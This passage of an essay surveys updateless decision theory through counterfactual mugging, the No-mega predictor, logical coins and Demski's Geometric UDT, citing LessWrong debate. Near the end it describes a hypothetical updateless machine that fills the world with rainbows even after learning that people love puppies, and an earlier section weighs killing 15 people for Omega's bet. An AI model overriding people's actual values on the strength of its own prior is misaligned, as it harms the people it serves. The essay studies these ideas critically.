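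Since the commitment happens at a particular time, a causalist who makes it today still has no reason to pay a predictor who studied them yesterday. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for humans, because nobody has yet predicted them accurately enough. But it matters a great deal for the AI system in the retro blackmail case, because someone already has its original code.

A commenter whom Schmied addresses as "Wei", evidently Wei Dai, objected to giving up the word "rational". He thought it was too early to accept that people should force their future selves to be irrational, since there might be a more elegant account in which people simply always do what is rational. Schmied replied that rationality could have two sides, one about how to evaluate a choice, as in the dispute between CDT and EDT, and the other about whether to update first. Dai answered that he wanted to get the concept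 right and feared that compromising to win people over would cause more confusion later. Schmied doesn't wholly believe in the new framing either, and thinks that any full justification of these choices has to include some claim about which possible worlds are real.

The disagreement is partly verbal, as Carlsmith suspected of the whole dispute, but it affects what we can tell the agent in Nesov's story if it has never made the great commitment. If paying is rational, as Dai's theory implies, the agent has a reason to hand over the $100. If paying is only something a wise agent would have committed to beforehand, this agent can commit now for the sake of future deals and still keep its money.

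## From which beliefs should the policy be chosen?

An agent needs a probability for heads to work out which policy was best beforehand, and it is unclear which probability it should use. The agent in Nesov's story first hears of the coin after it has landed, so it never gave heads an even chance while waiting for the result. The coin is also deterministic, so someone who knew enough physics could have foreseen tails a century earlier. By that person's beliefs, paying would lose $100 and gain nothing.

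People who say "one half" are reconstructing beliefs that the agent might have had. Demski (2024) points out in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* that Omega announces tails in the problem as told. Anyone who applies UDT to it has to construct a *prior*, a set of initial probabilities, in which heads is as likely as tails. With Nesov's stakes, a rough estimate is enough, because paying is the better policy even at a 1 per cent chance of heads.

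### The marble in the urn

A Less Wrong post by MBlume, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), removes this margin by making the stakes equal. An urn holds one marble. If it is red, Omega gives the agent 1,000 units of utility, provided the agent would have paid had it been blue. If it is blue, Omega asks for 1,000 units. Paying is the better policy only if red had a probability above one half. But the agent has spent years investigating the marble, and its probability for red has risen and fallen. Other people have also been collecting evidence and betting on the colour in a prediction market, without the agent's knowledge. Omega finds that the marble is blue and shows the agent a chart of the market's prices over several years.

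With some made-up probabilities, the value of paying looks like this:

| Whose beliefs, and when | Probability of red | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ten years ago | 0.70 | +400 |
| The agent last week | 0.45 | −100 |
| The market last week | 0.60 | +200 |
| The agent after Omega's announcement | 0 | −1,000 |

One reader answered that the agent should use all the information it has, as it always does. But that includes the fact that the marble is blue, so the agent would refuse. Another commenter replied that the relevant probability is that of red given that the game took place at all, but conceded that it is tricky to say what information this includes. This commenter compared the problem to hindsight bias in the law. A court deciding whether a surgeon was careless must ask how risky the operation looked when it began, even though everyone now knows that the patient died.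 The court can at least judge from the day of the operation, but the marble may have been in the urn since before the agent was born, so there is no obvious date for the agent to judge from.

The updateless procedure partly answers this question, because a policy can prescribe different acts for different findings. Suppose that, had the marble been red, Omega would have predicted the behaviour of an agent with the same notes and chart. Then what the agent does with those notes matters only in worlds where it has them, and its best policy is to pay if the notes and chart together make red more likely than blue. The agent should therefore use its years of research when choosing a policy, but not the announcement that the marble is blue, because what Omega gives in the red case depends on how the agent would respond to that announcement.

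Two agents with the same notes may still read them differently if they started from different priors.

### First beliefs and ideal beliefs

Meacham's rule, to do whatever you would have wanted to bind yourself to do, relies on the agent's initial credences, or degrees of belief. These could be the first credences it ever had. Meacham finds that uncomfortable, because it seems arbitrary to favour an agent's first credences over, say, its last. He is more attracted to the credences the agent *ought* to have if it had no evidence at all, which he calls ur-priors. Dennis Whitcomb suggested to him a related reading, that the initial credences are the ones an ideal subject in the agent's situation would start with.

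Which reading is right matters when an agent's first credences already settle the outcome. Meacham imagines an evidentialist who faces Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and has been certain from the beginning of what the boxes hold. Even if she can bind herself, she takes both, because she never expected taking one box to make her rich. Similarly, an agent that came into existence certain that Omega's coin would land tails has always valued paying at −$100. It should refuse if the policy is chosen from its first credences, but pay if the policy is chosen from ur-priors, since nobody ought to be certain how a coin will land without evidence.

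Meacham doesn't think his evidentialist's poverty counts against her decision rule. If she doesn't know how reliable the predictor is, the case takes advantage of her ignorance. If she does, her certainty conflicts with the chances, so it is no surprise that she does badly.

Ur-priors don't depend on the accidents of an agent's birth, but philosophers disagree about whether every agent has the same one. Objective Bayesians think so, while subjective Bayesians allow different agents to have different ones. On the subjective view, two agents might know exactly the same things about Omega and both follow Meacham's rule, yet only one of them should pay.

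### No-mega

A comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* introduces a second predictor, No-mega, which is as trustworthy as Omega but asks for nothing. No-mega gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have refused to pay Omega on tails. When the agent opens a magic box it owns, No-mega comes out with probability *p*, and Omega comes out with probability 1 − *p* and tosses its coin.

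A payer gets nothing from No-mega and expects $4,950 from Omega, so paying is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950. Refusing is worth *p* × $10,000. Paying is the better policy only if *p* is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.33. (A later comment arrives at 9/29, or about 0.31, because it sets the price at a tenth of the prize.)

| Probability of No-mega | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4,950 | $0 |
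| 0.1 | $4,455 | $1,000 |
| 0.3 | $3,465 | $3,000 |
| 0.5 | $2,475 | $5,000 |

If an agent with no evidence has as much reason to expect No-mega as Omega, *p* is one half and the agent should refuse.

The natural reply is that the agent is not in that position, because it has already met Omega. According to one commenter, once Omega has appeared, the chance that it exists is about 1, while the chance that No-mega exists is still almost zero. Another commenter objected that an updateless agent can't use this reply. If the agent reasons from the beliefs it had before it knew which predictor it would meet, it has to consider No-mega. If it uses everything it knows now, it also knows that the coin landed tails, so paying only loses money.

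I. J. Good's assumptions help show why the objection is right about a fully updateless agent. Meeting Omega rules out the worlds where No-mega came out of the box, but No-mega's payment in those worlds depends on what the agent would do if it met Omega. The agent therefore can't treat the meeting as ordinary evidence, for the same reason it can't treat tails that way.

An agent could choose its policy from beliefs in between, knowing that Omega has offered the deal but not how the coin landed. Paying is then worth $4,950 in expectation, and Nesov's own calculation uses these beliefs. But Omega announces the deal and the result together, so an agent that updates only on the deal needs a reason beyond the fact that doing so gives the answer payers want.

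The agent could also remain fully updateless and argue about the prior. One commenter observed that there might equally well be a Metanomega, which pays people who *would* have paid Omega. If it offers the same $10,000 and is just as likely as No-mega, the two cancel out and only Omega's deal affects the choice. Another, narrower reply is evidently by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that he would collect the $10,000 only if No-mega predicted what he would do knowing about No-mega, since someone who has never heard of it has no reason to refuse Omega on its account.

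### When Omega asks for lives

One of Nesov's readers proposed a version with higher stakes. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks the agent to murder 15 people. Had it landed heads, Omega might have explained how to build a friendly artificial intelligence. Another reader answered that they would "of course" commit the murders if Omega was trustworthy.

The argument for paying in Nesov's story also applies when lives are at stake instead of money. Suppose Omega asks the agent to kill 15 people on tails, and would have saved 1,500 lives on heads if the agent's policy was to kill. If the agent values every life equally, that policy has an expected value of 0.5 × 1,500 − 0.5 × 15 = 742.5 lives before the toss. The possible gain is 100 times the possible loss, as in Nesov's story.

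One commenter replied that anybody who seems to face this choice is more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega. An updateless agent can use this reply, because a deluded agent hears the same request and follows the same policy. Let *r* be the prior probability that Omega really plays this game, and *m* the prior probability of a delusion in which Omega seems to ask for 15 lives. Killing saves an average of 742.5 lives in the first case and loses 15 in the second, so it is worse than refusing if *m* is more than 49.5 times *r*. For people like us, *m* is surely much larger than that. The same threshold applies to Nesov's $100 if *m* is the probability of meeting a swindler with the same story.

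Other commenters said this avoided the question. One asked everybody to imagine a world in which Omega is familiar and has long kept promises of this kind. The commenter felt much less uncomfortable about a whole society facing such dilemmas, and concluded that some of the resistance to killing had been social rather than ethical.

Someone who would pay the $100 can still refuse to kill if they think saving 1,500 people doesn't justify murdering 15. But they would also turn down the deal before the toss, so tails creates no conflict for them. Someone who would accept the deal before the toss, but after tails can't bring themselves to kill for a rescue that will never happen, has the same reason for refusing as someone who keeps the $100. If that reason is good enough when lives are at stake, a payer has to explain why it isn't good enough for money.

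### Situations that nobody foresaw

Going back to earlier beliefs is useful only if those beliefs covered the case. *Embedded Agency* explains why they may not have. Bayesian reasoning starts with a large collection of possible worlds and eliminates those that conflict with the evidence. But an agent that is part of its world is smaller than that world, so it can't store even one complete and accurate description of it. Sooner or later the agent will face something its earlier self never considered, and it will have no earlier judgement to follow.

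Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, propose that when an updateless agent thinks of a new possibility, it should work out which prior it ought to have started with had it been aware of that possibility, and then follow the best policy by that prior. They call such an agent open-minded, in contrast to a closed-minded agent, which sticks to its old plan.

In their example, Alice plays chicken against a predictor that moves first, and each can dare or swerve. Alice plans to dare whatever happens, because a sensible predictor will foresee this and swerve. But the predictor dares, and it occurs to her that it may be crazy and would have dared whatever her plan was. She would lose 10 in a crash and 1 by swerving. If she is open-minded, she now swerves as long as she thinks a crazy predictor deserved a prior probability above one tenth. A sensible predictor can exploit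 this by daring on purpose to make her consider this possibility. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always be both best by the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation, and they prefer to accept the exploitation.

They don't discuss Omega's coin, but an open-minded agent would apparently pay. Omega's announcement makes it aware of a kind of deal it had never considered, so it revises its prior to include it. Once the agent understands the deal, it can conceive of both heads and tails, so learning that the coin landed tails is ordinary evidence rather than a new idea, and the agent leaves the even chances in its prior alone. This supplies the missing reason for updating on only the half of the announcement that describes the deal.

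But it doesn't get rid of No-mega. If a bystander mentions No-mega, the agent has to revise its prior again, and whether it pays then depends on how much probability it thinks No-mega should have had. Macé and colleagues leave open how the agent should make such revisions. They mention a popular rule, *reverse Bayesianism*, under which the possibilities an agent had already considered keep their relative probabilities when it thinks of a new one. The rule would keep heads and tails equally likely, but it doesn't determine whether No-mega's probability should be above or below 0.33.

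### A prior that evidence never corrects

A poor prior usually does limited harm to an updating agent, because agents with different priors tend to agree once they have seen enough evidence. The 2025 post *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* argues that updateless agents do not have this protection.

In Demski's Lizard World example, an agent initially thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of ending up among lizards who value updating for its own sake and reward anyone whose policy is to update, including on Earth. The agent finds itself on Earth and soon has overwhelming evidence that it isn't in Lizard World. But the lizards' reward depends on what the agent does on Earth, so an updateless agent has to keep counting that reward. If the reward is large enough, the agent refuses to pay Omega, even though it is almost certain it will never meet the lizards.

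If the lizards' offer starts out as improbable as Omega's deal, it outweighs that deal whenever it is above $4,950. Its probability doesn't have to be anywhere near 50 per cent.

This failure to learn is only partial. The agent still uses its evidence about the weather or the price of bread, because nobody in another world rewards it for ignoring that evidence. LessWrong's topic page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, describes UDT as working well in well-defined problems to which the prior gives high probability, but adds that it "in some senses, does not learn".

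In a comment on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it reacts to whatever it learns as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but replies that everything then depends on what the past self believed. Letting one's actions depend on a piece of information helps in some situations and invites exploitation in others, and he thinks any rule for telling them apart must itself depend on a prior. He grants that updatelessness is exactly what someone needs if they simply want to do as well as possible by a given prior. If that prior gives heads an even chance and contains no lizards, the agent pays. But Soto argues that an agent may not have a prior that deserves so much trust.

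*Existing UDTs* also asks how far back an agent should go for the beliefs it uses to choose its policy. People may have examined the agent's design before deciding whether to build it, which suggests going back to before it existed, when it could have known only what pure reason supplies. The post reports that a week of conversations with updateless decision theorists produced no agreed answer. It suggests Son of EDT as an alternative, in which the agent makes its commitments now, using everything it currently knows. The agent in Nesov's story hears of the deal too late to commit, so it keeps its money. The post concedes that an agent free to rewrite itself from the moment of its creation could still commit while knowing almost nothing.

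### Logical coins

Choosing a standpoint is harder still if the coin is logical. Suppose Omega asks for $100 because the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is even. An agent that hasn't worked out the digit can treat odd and even as equally likely, but once it has, it isn't clear which beliefs it should go back to. An ideal reasoner would know every digit of pi without any evidence about the world, so if the agent should choose by that reasoner's ur-prior, it should refuse. A less than ideal agent might go back to the beliefs it had before it did the calculation. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) starts from the view that a "stupid" agent, meaning one that can't compute the digit, should pay.

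*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), however, imagines an AI that can't calculate the millionth digit of pi and has to write a more powerful program to face Omega in its place. To the AI this is a bet that wins $10,000 or loses $100 at even odds, so it writes a program that pays. The program will then hand over the $100 even if the answer is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. *Existing UDTs* objects that such an agent could follow a stupid strategy for ever because it was once wrong about mathematics. Wei Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists the logical version among several problems that UDT has revealed and that, as far as he knows, nobody has definitively solved. He doesn't propose a replacement, but writes that he is no longer sure UDT is even on the right track.

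### Partly updateless agents

A commenter on Soto's post proposes that an agent update on everything it computes and nothing it observes. Such an agent pays if Omega's coin is empirical and refuses if the coin is logical and the agent has worked out the result. The commenter is willing to lose some money on logical coins so that the agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubts there is a sharp line between computing and observing. An agent can calculate a digit of pi, but it can also read the digit in a printed table or hear it from Omega, and the rule has to specify whether those count as observations.

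Demski would rather have the agent eventually update on old information. He imagines that Omega comes back every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid on tails. The calculation is the same each week, so an updateless agent never stops paying. After 100 weeks it has paid $10,000 for the sake of $1,000,000 that it would have received only if the coin had landed heads. Demski expects many readers who would pay once to feel foolish by then.

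Demski describes a condition called *Eventual Learning*, under which an agent chooses its policy from a prior that it gradually updates on its observations, starting with the oldest. If Omega keeps asking for payment over the same toss, the agent might pay for some weeks, but it must eventually update on the toss and stop. If Omega asks only once, the agent pays if it hasn't yet updated on the toss, so its choice depends on how fast it updates. Demski wants the updating to be slow enough that an agent facing a fresh coin each time would learn to pay.

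Payers object to Eventual Learning for the same reason they object to all updating. Before the toss, each further week of paying is worth another $4,950 in expectation, less any discount for the delay, so an agent that foresaw when it would stop would want to bind itself to continue. Demski, who doesn't insist that rationality requires Eventual Learning, replied in 2024 that he knew of no proof that updateless agents wouldn't also want to change themselves, and he suspected that one with a very broad prior would have good reason to. In 2025, Demski and two colleagues sketched conditions under which several kinds of updateless agent keep their decision rule.

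Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) replaces the original prior with the result of a bargain. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and treats each one as a party to a negotiation, with updating as the fallback if they can't agree. It then picks the policy that maximises the product of the parties' gains over that fallback, which is the Nash bargaining solution. No party does worse than it would if the agent updated.

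Demski wants to prevent disasters like the following. A machine thinks humans are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies, and will find out which as soon as someone switches it on. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Under either hypothesis, what the machine would do in the world where the other one is true counts just as much. Making rainbows in both worlds then has an expected value of 0.5 × 200 = 100, while making whatever humans turn out to value has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95. An updateless machine therefore makes rainbows even after learning that humans love puppies. A commenter thought this was the right answer, given values that ignore which world is real. Demski replied that it would still be an avoidable catastrophe for people who in fact love puppies.

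If heads and tails are separate parties to the bargain, the agent doesn't pay Omega. The tails party would lose $100, and as Demski noticed in 2024, the heads party has nothing to offer in return. He suggested that paying might make sense as part of a larger agreement. Suppose Omega attaches a second deal to the same toss with the sides reversed, asking for $100 on heads and giving $10,000 on tails to agents that would have paid on heads. A policy of paying in both deals brings $9,900 however the coin lands, so both parties accept it. An agent that updates on the result of the toss refuses to pay in either deal and gets nothing.

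With only one deal, whether the agent pays depends on how it divides its prior. If a single hypothesis covers the whole game, including both results of the toss, the agent pays, because paying is worth $4,950 under that hypothesis. Demski suggests giving more probable hypotheses more weight so that the division matters less, but this doesn't help here, because the tails party does better under the fallback than by paying, however little weight it has.
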